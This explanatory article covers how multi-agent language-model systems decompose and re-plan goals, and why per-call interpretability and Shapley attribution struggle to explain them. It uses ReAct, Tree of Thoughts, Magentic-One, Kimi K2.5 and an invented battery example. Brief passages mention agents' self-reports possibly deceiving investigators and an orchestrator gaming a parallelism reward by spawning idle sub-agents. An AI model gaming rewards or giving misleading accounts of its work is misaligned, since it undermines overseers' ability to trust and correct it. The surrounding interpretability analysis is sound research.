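# Interpreting Reasoning and Planning in Multi-Agent AI Systems

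## How do language-model systems split a goal into sub-tasks?

A multi-agent AI system uses several instances of a language model to pursue one goal. It divides the goal into smaller tasks, gives each task to an instance with its own instructions, and combines the results. Programmers use such systems to edit and test code, and mathematicians have begun to use them for proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a system that imitates a research group and whose agents share a graph of verified facts.

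Interpreting a multi-agent system means working out why it produced a particular result. The explanation depends partly on how the system divided the work (decomposition) and partly on how it revised the plan after work began (re-planning). In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) described the reasoning in multi-agent systems as "nested and emergent" and asked who decomposed the goal and why the system re-planned a sub-task. They argued that methods built to explain a single model cannot answer such questions. Any answer has to start from how the system divides the work, which varies a good deal between systems.

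### Model calls and the code around them

A large language model is a neural network that receives a text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Receiving a text and producing the whole continuation is one model call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context is everything the model receives in that call, such as instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and documents. While processing the context, the network computes very many intermediate values, called activations. The other agents in a system normally receive only the output text. A later call has no access to an earlier one unless the program copies the earlier text into the new context.

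The harness is the ordinary code around the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as model + harness, where the harness includes all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. The harness also supplies the tools, functions such as a web search or a code interpreter. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in a set format. The harness recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context of the next call.

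Liu also defines a harness more narrowly, as context management, which is the function that matters most for interpretation. A model can use only what is in its context and what it learned in training, so the code that assembles the context strongly influences what the model does next. In coding agents, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), the harness selects and compresses the history, assembles the next prompt and determines whether the agent gives a final answer or calls another tool. Developers revise this code far more often than they retrain models, and a single update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. The way a system splits a goal therefore usually comes partly from text that a model wrote and partly from code that a programmer wrote.

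### ReAct: a plan inside one context

The simplest arrangement runs one model in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined chain-of-thought prompting with action generation, which researchers had mostly studied separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer but cannot check them against the world. In action generation, a model issues commands without writing down any reasoning.

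At step *t*, an agent has a context cₜ, which consists of all earlier observations and actions plus the latest observation, and it chooses an action from a set A of things it can do in its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language and each element of L is a thought. A thought does not affect the environment or return an observation. It only changes the context to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), which can influence later thoughts and actions.

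For question answering, the model used Wikipedia through three actions. It could search for an entity, which returned the first five sentences of the entity's page; look up a string, which returned the next sentence containing it; or finish with an answer. A run can begin with a thought that divides the question into steps, such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z". The model then writes a search action, and the harness fetches the sentences and appends them as an observation. In its next thought, the model may extract a fact from those sentences, or note that the page lacks the fact and propose a different search term. This repeats until the model writes the finish action or runs out of steps.

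The decomposition here is a sentence in the model's own context. No other component parses it as a plan or enforces it, and the model re-plans by writing a new thought that departs from an earlier one. The sentence is also shaped by examples, because Yao and colleagues placed six hand-written runs in the context for the HotpotQA question set and three for Fever, and the model followed their format. In tasks with long series of actions, such as text games, they left the timing of thoughts to the model, so many actions in those runs have no written reason beside them.

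The 2022 results, from Google's PaLM-540B model, are now useful mainly for the kinds of error they revealed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct answered 27.4 per cent correctly, slightly below the 29.4 per cent for chain of thought. On Fever, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent and chain of thought 56.3 per cent. The team then read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them successful. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. However, faulty reasoning caused 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, compared with 16 per cent of chain of thought's. In one frequent pattern, the model using ReAct got stuck in a loop, repeating the same thoughts and actions.

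The researchers added a rule outside the model for cases in which ReAct found no answer. If it had none after seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on Fever, the system left the loop, sampled several separate chains of thought and took the most common answer. A reader could not learn the reason for this switch from the thoughts alone, because it was a step limit that the researchers had chosen.

### Tree of thoughts: a search over partial solutions

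A ReAct run follows a single sequence of steps, so if the first step is bad, the later ones build on it unless the model detects the error. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces this sequence with a search over a tree, an idea taken from work on human problem-solving by Allen Newell and others in the 1950s. Each node of the tree is a state s = [x, z₁ … zᵢ], which contains the problem *x* and the thoughts written so far. A thought is one intermediate step towards a solution. It may be a few words in a crossword, one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a paragraph of planning for a piece of writing.

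A program runs the search and calls the model for two jobs. The first is to propose several possible next thoughts from a given state, either as independent samples, which suits long and varied thoughts, or as a list in a single call, which avoids duplicates when the thoughts are short. The second is to rate the resulting states, either one at a time ("sure", "maybe", "impossible", or a number) or by a vote among them. In breadth-first search, the program keeps the *b* best states at each level. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising state downwards, and if a state's rating is at or below a threshold, it backtracks to the parent to try another branch.

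In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and also 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The second proposal cannot lead to 24, so it should be rated low and dropped. After the first, the model can compute 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. The researchers asked for three ratings of each candidate and kept the best five states at each level.

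In results from May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of 100 fairly hard games with chain of thought and 74 per cent with the tree search. The tree search still solved 45 per cent when it kept only one state per level. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a short calculation often shows that a state is hopeless. About 60 per cent of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, often through a choice as small as "4 + 9". Running chain of thought 100 times on each game, and counting the game as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the rate to only 49 per cent.

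The researchers divided the solution into three equations, the model proposed candidates and rated them, and the search program chose among them by a fixed rule. The winning branch contains no record of the branches the program discarded, because the model receives only the current state when it proposes a next step. An investigator therefore needs the ratings and the selection rule, as well as the text of the solution, to learn why the system chose one path over another.

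### Magentic-One: an orchestrator with two loops

ReAct and tree of thoughts can each run on a single model. Other systems distribute a goal over several agents using an orchestrator, a model or program that divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and decides what happens next. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) fully describes one such system from Microsoft Research, whose code is also published. The system's orchestrator is a language model with four sub-agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which is ordinary software with no language model, runs them.

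The orchestrator works in an outer and an inner loop and keeps a written record for each. The outer loop's record is called the task ledger. When a request arrives, the orchestrator first lists in the ledger the facts given in the request, the facts it will have to look up, the facts it can derive by reasoning or computation, and its educated guesses about the rest. It then uses the descriptions of the four sub-agents to write a plan in ordinary language, a sequence of steps with an agent assigned to each. For a request to survey last month's papers on AI safety and present them in slides, the plan might assign WebSurfer to find and download the papers, FileSurfer to extract their contents, and Coder to write a program that builds the slides.

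The inner loop carries out the plan, and its record is the progress ledger. In every round the orchestrator answers five questions:

- Has the team satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The chosen agent then acts and reports, and the next round begins. The orchestrator also counts stalled rounds. When the count passes a limit, the orchestrator returns to the outer loop, reviews what may have gone wrong, and revises the ledger and the plan.

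Fourney and colleagues compare the plan's role to that of a chain of thought, in that it serves as a hint in the context that neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agents have to follow. In one experiment, they removed Coder and ComputerTerminal from the team and gave the remaining agents a task that seemed to require running a program. FileSurfer read the program instead and predicted its output. After each revision of the plan, all agents clear their contexts. The sub-agents then work from the new instructions and whatever the orchestrator has written into the ledger, without the conversation that led to the change.

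When the team swapped in a simple orchestrator that only picked the next speaker, performance on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, fell by 31 per cent. The swap removed the ledgers, the plan, the progress checks, the loop detection and the specific instructions all at once, so the result supports the whole package but provides little evidence of how much explicit planning contributes by itself.

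Fourney and colleagues point out that agents could instead pass control directly to one another without a central orchestrator, or that an orchestrator could write its plan as an executable program and follow it exactly. The second design would make the plan a much better guide to the system's behaviour, but would make the system less flexible.

### Sub-agents created during a run

Magentic-One uses the same team of agents for every task. Its designers considered this a limitation because agents with nothing to do distract the orchestrator, and the orchestrator can't add expertise that the team lacks. Newer systems let the orchestrator create sub-agents during the task.

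In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe any agent by four entries, Φ = (I, C, T, M): an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The orchestrator has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a sub-agent from the four entries and runs it, and Finish(*y*) ends the run with the answer *y*. The sub-agent runs on model M, can use only the tools in T, and sees only I and C. It typically returns a short summary of its result, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator adds this to its own context and chooses the next sub-task. It therefore splits the goal one step at a time, and a complete plan may never exist at any one moment.

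An orchestrator can also start many sub-agents together. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, introduced the name Agent Swarm for a framework from the Chinese company Moonshot in which an orchestrator, trained for this purpose, creates specialised sub-agents and runs them in parallel. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, defined the term more generally. In their definition, a single orchestrator plans the work, creates and coordinates the sub-agents, and combines their results. It creates the sub-agents at run time, with roles, models, tools and contexts to suit the task, and the run must include stages at which more than one of them is working. Magentic-One does not qualify because its team is fixed and its orchestrator chooses one agent at a time to act next. Elsewhere, "swarm" often means a group with no central coordinator.

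The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites figures that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, reports for its own models: up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures are maximums and don't show the size of a typical run.

Some systems have a sub-agent divide the task. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation in office-like work, offers the main agent three types of sub-agent: a planner that decomposes tasks and analyses the dependencies between them, an explorer that gathers information without changing anything, and a coder that runs commands and produces files. For a job that spans several systems, the human-written prompt suggests launching the planner first, then assigning the parts it defines to explorers and coders in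 parallel or in sequence. For three independent monthly summaries, it suggests launching three coders at once.

Whether splitting a goal helps depends on the task and on what the comparison holds fixed. With Gemini 3 Flash, Ruan and colleagues report 80 per cent on GAIA for AOrchestra and 49 per cent for a plain ReAct loop. But with DeepSeek V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the single agent Mini-SWE scored 84 per cent and AOrchestra 76. Gao and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on eight kinds of task, and its average score rose from 23.8 alone to 33.1 as an orchestrator, though in that role it could pass work to other models. It scored lower as an orchestrator than alone on two of the eight, downloading batches of files and diagnosing failures from logs and other system data. Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator decomposed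 tasks, delegated them and merged the results, and merging received the lowest grades.

### How the mechanisms nest

These mechanisms combine easily. The orchestrator in AOrchestra does not depend on how a sub-agent works internally, and Ruan and colleagues name a simple ReAct loop as one possibility. The orchestrator treats the whole loop as a single action, in which it sends an instruction and receives a summary. During that action, the sub-agent may write a dozen thoughts and run a dozen searches, and its first thought may divide the sub-task in a way the orchestrator never specified. A sub-agent with a difficult calculation could use a tree of thoughts, whose search program discards branches that no other agent sees. A sub-agent can also act as an orchestrator. Ruan and colleagues cite THREAD, a system in which sub-agents recursively spawn further sub-agents.

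In a nested system, the plan is spread across several places. Part of it is text in the orchestrator's ledger, part is a thought in a sub-agent's context, and part may be a list of states in a search program's memory. Instructions pass down between these places as text, and results pass back up. At each boundary, a model or a piece of code selects what to include. A number that a sub-agent finds two levels down may be summarized twice before it reaches the orchestrator, and the summaries may omit the page it came from.

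### An invented example: three batteries

Later sections also use the following invented example. A user asks which of three home batteries, X, Y and Z, costs least per kilowatt-hour (kWh) over ten years. Each battery stores 10 kWh and goes through at most one cycle (a full charge and discharge) a day. A battery can therefore complete up to 3,650 cycles in ten years, or fewer if it wears out earlier. The cost per kWh is the purchase price divided by the energy the battery delivers in that time.

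| Battery | Price | Rated life in cycles | Energy over ten years | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $4,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 kWh | $0.20 |
| Y | $5,000 | 4,000 | 36,500 kWh | $0.14 |
| Z | $6,000 | 6,000 | 36,500 kWh | $0.16 |

The correct answer is Y. The system that receives the question has a two-loop orchestrator, modeled on Magentic-One's, and three sub-agents, A, B and C. Sub-agents can create more sub-agents, and those that read documents use a ReAct loop.

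1. The orchestrator divides the task. It assigns the prices to A, the cycle life to B and the calculation to C.
2. A reports the three prices correctly.
3. B splits its part again and creates one sub-agent to read the datasheets and another to read the warranties.
4. The datasheet reader opens the sheet of the wrong model in place of Y's, a standby battery with a rated life of 200 cycles.
5. B passes on the figure of 200 cycles for Y without its source.
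6. C calculates a cost of $2.50 per kWh for Y, more than ten times the cost of either rival and hardly plausible.
7. The orchestrator notes a lack of progress, sets its stall counter to 1 and asks C to recalculate.
8. C works from the same inputs and repeats its result.
9. The counter reaches 2, the limit in this invented system, and the orchestrator re-plans. The new plan compares the batteries by purchase price alone.
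10. The system answers that X costs least, which is wrong.

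## Why does explaining each model call leave the plan unexplained?

In the battery example, sub-agent C did its arithmetic correctly, but the system still gave the wrong answer. An accurate explanation of C's call would trace its figure of $2.50 per kWh to two numbers in its context, the price of $5,000 and the rated life of 200 cycles. It would not reveal that the 200 cycles belonged to a different battery, or why the orchestrator later stopped comparing costs per kWh.

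Zhu and colleagues argue that established interpretability methods are "local and model-centric", while the reasoning of a multi-agent system is global and unfolds dynamically. They accept that the methods work on individual components, but doubt that explaining each component explains the whole system. Their position paper includes no experiments, so their argument rests on reasoning and the work they cite.

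### Local, global, dynamic and nested

Zhu and colleagues do not formally define these words, but their usage is clear enough to apply. An explanation is local if it covers one output of one model for one input. LIME, a common method for producing local explanations, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that shows which parts of the input mattered. For C's call, it would pick out the price and the cycle count. But explaining a multi-agent system may mean explaining a whole sequence of interactions, and LIME needs a fixed list of features to vary.

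A property of a run is global if it depends on several calls and on the code between them. The final answer about the batteries depended on the datasheet reader's choice of page, B's omission of the source, the stall limit of 2 in the harness, and the orchestrator's new plan. No single call had all of these in its context. (Elsewhere in the field, a "global" explanation usually means a summary of how one model behaves over many inputs, which would not help here.)

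Reasoning is dynamic if earlier outputs determine what later calls receive. C ran its second calculation only because the orchestrator had recorded a lack of progress after the first, and the plan changed at step 9. An explanation of how the original plan led to the three assignments would describe a plan that no longer applied when the system answered.

Reasoning is nested if one component's single step contains the reasoning of others. The orchestrator received B's report as one result, but to produce it, B had split its part again and two readers had each run a ReAct loop. Even a thorough explanation of the orchestrator's call can trace the number back only to the text B sent, which didn't give its source.

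### Putting the explanations together

An investigator could explain every call separately and then try to combine the results, but one obstacle is that the explanations come in different forms. If the datasheet reader receives its page as an image, a saliency map would mark the pixels that most affected its reading. For C, another method would score the words in the context, and the harness would supply a log entry showing that the stall counter had reached 2. Zhu and colleagues object that such results have no common measure, so nobody can compare a patch of pixels with a log entry to decide which contributed more to the failure. This is true of the scores, but less of a problem for the content. The number 200 appears in the reader's output and again in C's input, so an investigator can use it to connect the two calls without comparing any units.

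Errors also surface late. Zhu and colleagues describe a perception error at step *t* that constrains the reasoning at *t* + 2, influences the choice of tool at *t* + 4 and causes a visible failure at *t* + 7. In the battery run, the reader opened the wrong sheet at step 4, an implausible cost appeared at step 6, and the wrong answer came at step 10. By then the answer no longer used the faulty number, because the new plan ignored cycle life. Someone who explained only the last call would find that it correctly picked the lowest price.

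The last obstacle is that production systems serve many users at once. If two people ask about batteries at the same moment and the harness writes both runs to one log, the log may contain two cycle lives of 200 with nothing to connect either to a request. Zhu and colleagues consider it intractable to work out which request failed in such conditions, and whether a bad decision or a shortage of shared resources caused the failure. The harness can solve part of this problem by attaching a run identifier to every call, but that does not help when runs affect each other, for example when one user's job exhausts a shared quota and another user's search fails. Zhu and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens.

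### Shapley values in a pipeline

Zhu and colleagues are most specific about SHAP, a widely used explanation method based on the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), machine-learning researchers treat each feature, token or data point as a "player" and calculate its contribution to a prediction. In a multi-agent system, the players would be agents or other components.

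Let N be the set of all *n* players and v(S) the result that a subset S achieves. The share of player *i* is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the group S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a player adds when the players join one at a time in random order. All the shares together equal v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full group and the empty one.

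Zhu and colleagues object that the formula needs a result for all 2ⁿ subsets of components, but most subsets in a pipeline are undefined or certain to fail, such as a calculator with no figures to work on. They add that the components multiply one another's effects, so performance does not divide into independent contributions.

A small case tests both objections. Take a pipeline with a reader, a calculator and a writer, which succeeds (v = 1) only if all three are present and fails (v = 0) otherwise. The reader's share comes from four subsets:

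| Already present | Weight | Reader adds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator and writer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The same calculation gives the reader, the calculator and the writer one third each. The value is defined once someone assigns zero to the subsets that cannot produce an output. *HiveMind* (2025) uses this convention for agents with strict dependencies and saves work by skipping those subsets. The formula also allows the multiplication, because the function v can take any form. When a result requires several players together, the formula splits it equally among them.

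Equal thirds only reflect that the pipeline needed all three components. If the reader component opens the wrong datasheet, the full set fails as well, so v is zero for every subset and every component gets zero. The shares would be the same if the writer had failed instead. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that SHAP cannot usefully assign credit in such a pipeline, but wrong to attribute this to undefined subsets.

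Counting only the orders in which the pipeline can run does not help, because only one order remains (reader, calculator, writer), and the writer gets all the credit since the pipeline succeeds only once the writer is added. Game theorists have long studied the general problem of dependent players. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) cites a 1992 paper by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern on Shapley values under precedence constraints, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) traces work on restricted cooperation back to the 1970s.

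### Replacing a component instead of removing it

A component that can't be removed may still be replaceable. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. In the baseline, a weak model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four. The researchers then had a stronger model take over every possible combination of the modules, 16 in all, and measured how often each version of the agent succeeded. Because every combination can run, every v(S) is measured and none has to be set to zero by convention.

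The shares now add up to the gain over the baseline. On operating-system tasks, giving all four modules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from about 1 to 61 per cent. Reasoning accounted for about 46 of those 60 percentage points, planning for 8 and action for 7, while reflection lowered the rate by about 1. These shares are far more informative than equal quarters, but they depend on the choice of baseline. On a robot task, the shares shifted when Yang and colleagues changed the baseline to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they compared the tested models in pairs, 92 per cent of the pairs kept their order for reasoning, 72 per cent for planning and 58 per cent for reflection, which is little more than the 50 per cent that unrelated rankings would give.

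A planning share of 8 points means that a better planner helped by that much on average. It does not explain why the planner divided a particular task as it did. The problem is deeper in systems that create sub-agents during a run, because the decomposition determines the players. Dividing credit among A, B and C assumes that the task consists of prices, cycle life and a calculation. If the orchestrator had given each battery to a different sub-agent, there would have been three different players.

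Replacing components can locate a fault if the substitutes are good enough. In the example of the reader, calculator and writer, let S now contain the components that stay as they were in the failed run, with a reliable substitute for each of the others. If only the reader is faulty, the pipeline fails whenever the reader is in S and succeeds otherwise, so the reader's share is −1 and the other two get 0. If the reader and the calculator are both faulty, each gets −1/2. The same formula that returned three zeros now identifies the broken component. This requires reliable substitutes and knowledge of the correct answer. If the substitutes always fail, replacement is no better than removal.

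A substitution also changes what happens afterwards. With a reliable datasheet reader, C would have calculated $0.14 for battery Y, the stall counter would have stayed at zero, and steps 7 to 9 would not have happened. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of methods that re-run a system with different subsets of agents, because each change alters the later contexts and may lead to different responses. Another weakness is the amount of computation, since ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and Moonshot's stated maximum of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5 gives more than 10³⁰.

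Their alternative needs only a single run. A language model traces which earlier statements support each scored part of the final output, and a program calculates each agent's share from those links. With three agents answering medical questions, this took about 14 model calls per question, versus about 96 for the exact Shapley calculation. The two methods ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agents in that system worked independently by design, which is the easy case. In four more complex workflows, the researchers inserted strong errors into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the score fell. An agent's share generally matched the damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but some agents that contributed little content could still make the whole system fail when corrupted. When two agents supplied the same essential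 input, removing either did little harm, so a removal test underrated both. A good measure of which agents contributed to a success can therefore identify the wrong agent as the cause of a failure.

### From many runs to one run

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to records of real agent runs. An agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, and GPT-5 checked the record of each run for six kinds of fault, such as losing track of the current state or picking an unsuitable tool. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted success from whether each fault was present, then used SHAP to rank the faults by their influence on its predictions. Departures from the user's intent ranked first, followed by lost state and incorrect tool calls.

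The ranking describes the whole set of runs, so it does not establish that lost state caused any particular run to fail. SHAP also explains the statistical model here, not the agent directly. GPT-5 flagged lost state in 53 per cent of failed runs, but also in 19 per cent of successful ones. It flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent), perhaps because the agent could recover from most of them.

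Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that checking a trace against a list of faults can diagnose a single run and that SHAP cannot. Their results support the claim about SHAP better than the claim about the checklist, because they don't compare GPT-5's flags with independently established causes. The sample is also small, and the paper's percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while elsewhere it gives 28 and 22. The agent worked alone, so the study provides no direct evidence about orchestrators and sub-agents.

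### Systems that investigators can question

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of language models as unusually easy to study. The paper comes from artificial life, a field that builds artificial systems with life-like behaviour. A classic example is the cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Anyone can use the rule to work out what a cell will do next, but one cell can do very little. A language model is complex and opaque inside, but people can read and edit its messages, memory files and tool calls. Unlike a cell, it can also answer an investigator who asks why it acted.

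Najarro and colleagues list six channels of evidence. Four come from existing work on single models: outward behaviour, the influence of parts of the input, the concepts that a model's activations represent, and the internal circuits that carry out a computation. They add conversation with the agent, including the steps it writes down as it works, and the traces that agents leave in a shared environment, such as files and tool calls. As an example of traces, they cite a simulated society of agents in which researchers used the agents' stored memories to reconstruct how information spread.

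In the battery run, an investigator would learn more from the traces than from questioning the agents. The reader's tool call contains the name of the datasheet it opened, so the investigator can see the mistake in the log. If asked about the 200 cycles, B could at best point to the reader's report, since B never saw the datasheet. The orchestrator might give a sensible account of why it re-planned without mentioning the stall limit, which is in the harness and may never have entered its context. Najarro and colleagues themselves warn that self-reports can deceive and recommend checking them against other channels. Zhu and colleagues add that the questions become part of the method, so two investigators who ask different follow-up questions may get different explanations.

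*Conversable Complexity* is also a perspective paper with no new experiment, and much of its disagreement with Zhu and colleagues comes from assuming a different level of access to the system. Najarro and colleagues assume a researcher who builds the system, can read everything in it and can change a file to see what happens. Zhu and colleagues are concerned with deployed systems, and they report that few of these keep detailed logs of reasoning and of messages between agents. Readable text also becomes hard to use when there is too much of it. One archive that Najarro and colleagues review holds millions of interactions among agents on a social platform. Another project, TerraLingua, uses an agent called the "AI Anthropologist" to interpret its society, but that agent's interpretations also need checking.

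### How much of the argument has support

Part of Zhu and colleagues' argument follows from how these systems pass text around, so it needs no experiment. As the battery example shows, an explanation confined to one call cannot include a rule that exists only in the harness, or a source that an agent left out of its summary for the agent above it.

They also make the much stronger claim that a system's behaviour "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations", and that researchers therefore need entirely new frameworks. They assert this without presenting a failure that a careful step-by-step account could not explain, and such an account can explain the battery failure. Given a complete trace, an investigator could follow the 200 cycles from C to B, from B to the reader and from the reader to the tool call, and then add the stall rule and the new plan. The separate explanations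 lacked the harness code and a record of the links between calls. Evidence for the claim would be a failure that remained puzzling to someone who had the full trace, the code and a good explanation of every call. Zhu and colleagues propose test systems with engineered failures, which would be a sensible place to look for one. Whether groups of agents have properties that their members lack is a separate question, which needs its own measures.

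Even a complete trace would leave one step of the battery run unexplained. The trace shows that the orchestrator decided to compare purchase prices, and the stall rule explains when it had to make a new plan. Neither explains why it chose to compare prices rather than, say, check the datasheet again. The orchestrator made this choice inside a single model call, so the missing explanation is local to that call.

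## Who decomposed the goal?

In the battery example, the orchestrator decomposed the goal in the sense that it wrote the three assignments. The user's wording, the developer's instructions and the orchestrator's training may each have steered it towards those three parts, and B later made a further division that never reached the orchestrator. A good log can show which component wrote a given sub-task, but it is often not enough to show whose earlier choices led that component to write it.

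### The user and the developer

The user supplies the goal and sometimes part of the division. Someone who asks for three monthly summaries has already named three parts, and an orchestrator that launches one sub-agent per month adds little to that division. In the battery question, the user named no parts but specified the measure, cost per kilowatt-hour over ten years. If the user had asked which battery was "best", the system would have had to choose a measure before dividing the goal.

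*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply-chain systems, describes such differences on a five-level scale. People own the goal at every level. A level 1 system mainly carries out tasks. At level 2 it also forms them, turning sub-goals into actions that software can execute. At level 3 it decomposes the goal into sub-goals, and at levels 4 and 5 it interprets the goal. The scale helps an organisation decide how much to entrust to a system. An investigator also needs to know which part of the system decomposed the goal.

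The part of a system that decomposes the goal may contain no model. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, built a system that works out the value added tax on cross-border sales. Santos fixed five sub-tasks in advance: classify the goods or services, determine which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier (the "reverse charge"). Santos also fixed their order, since some sub-tasks need the results of others.

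The orchestrator imitates Magentic-One's and keeps the same two ledgers, but it is ordinary code. It sends out each sub-task when its inputs are ready, checks the result against a set of rules, and retries a failed sub-task up to a limit. Only the workers call a language model. A log of this system would show the orchestrator assigning the rate lookup to a worker, even though Santos decided to include that lookup.

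Santos then varied how many workers shared the five sub-tasks. On 40 synthetic cases, each run five times, accuracy was 72 per cent with one worker, 83 per cent with two or three, and 77 per cent with five. The lead of two or three workers over five fell short of the standard Santos had set beforehand, so the study doesn't establish that a middle number is best. The typical first error was the choice of country with broad workers and the reverse charge with five narrow ones. Santos committed the rule for grouping the sub-tasks to the project's version history before inspecting any results, so there is a record, unusually, of who decomposed the goal and approximately when.

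### The orchestrator and its sub-agents

When a model writes the sub-tasks, the design of the system determines how easily an investigator can find them. In Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so its Delegate calls list every sub-task it created, each with criteria for success. If an orchestrator can also act directly, some of its sub-tasks may appear only as thoughts in its own context, as in ReAct.

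In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also record how the sub-tasks depend on one another. Their orchestrator first proposes a milestone, an intermediate objective that someone could check separately, and then writes a plan for it as a graph. Each node contains a sub-task and its assigned agent, and each arrow shows that one sub-task needs another's output. In the battery example, arrows would run from A's and B's sub-tasks to C's. The harness runs each sub-task as soon as its inputs are ready, and a model combines the results. The orchestrator then either proposes another milestone or answers.

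A sub-agent can divide its task further. B did this when it created two readers, although cycle life remains a single sub-task in the orchestrator's plan. Sub-agents in THREAD do this recursively. In MS-Eval, the main agent may assign parts that its planner sub-agent defined. In that case, an investigator who looked only at who sent each instruction would wrongly credit the main agent with the decomposition.

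### Proposer, scorer and selection rule

Tree of Thoughts divides each decision among a proposer, a scorer and a selection rule. The proposer and scorer are separate calls, usually to the same model with different prompts and contexts, and the selection rule is code.

Suppose the search fails on 4, 9, 10 and 13, which has a solution. The proposer may never have written a useful first step, or it may have written one that the scorer rated "impossible". The scorer may also have rated the step fairly, but the program dropped it because five other candidates rated higher. The final answer could look identical in all three cases, and only a log of every candidate and its rating would distinguish them.

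The rule also matters when the search succeeds. The same solution can begin with 13 − 9 = 4 or with 10 − 4 = 6. If the scorer rates these equally and the program can keep only one, a detail such as their order in a list, rather than a model's score, decides how the answer divides the puzzle. The code can matter a good deal overall, since the search solved far fewer games when the program kept only one state per level.

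### Orchestrators trained to divide work

Developers can influence how an orchestrator divides tasks through its prompt or through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained this way. The survey found public descriptions of parallel agents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as of May 2026, but no disclosure of whether the companies had trained the coordination itself.

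For *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen copies of an earlier version of the model. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which sub-agents worked well, so training everything together would have made it unclear which behaviour to reinforce. With the sub-agents frozen, the orchestrator can treat their reports like results from any other tool.

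The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the success and quality of the final solution. The parallelism term r_parallel rewards the creation of sub-agents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything through a single agent, a failure the team calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn a parallelism reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The completion term r_finish, based on the share of sub-agents that finish their sub-tasks, is meant to prevent this "spurious parallelism". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so only performance counts at the end.

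The team also limited how long a run could take, and it counted time in a way that favours parallel work. In each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ [ S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ]

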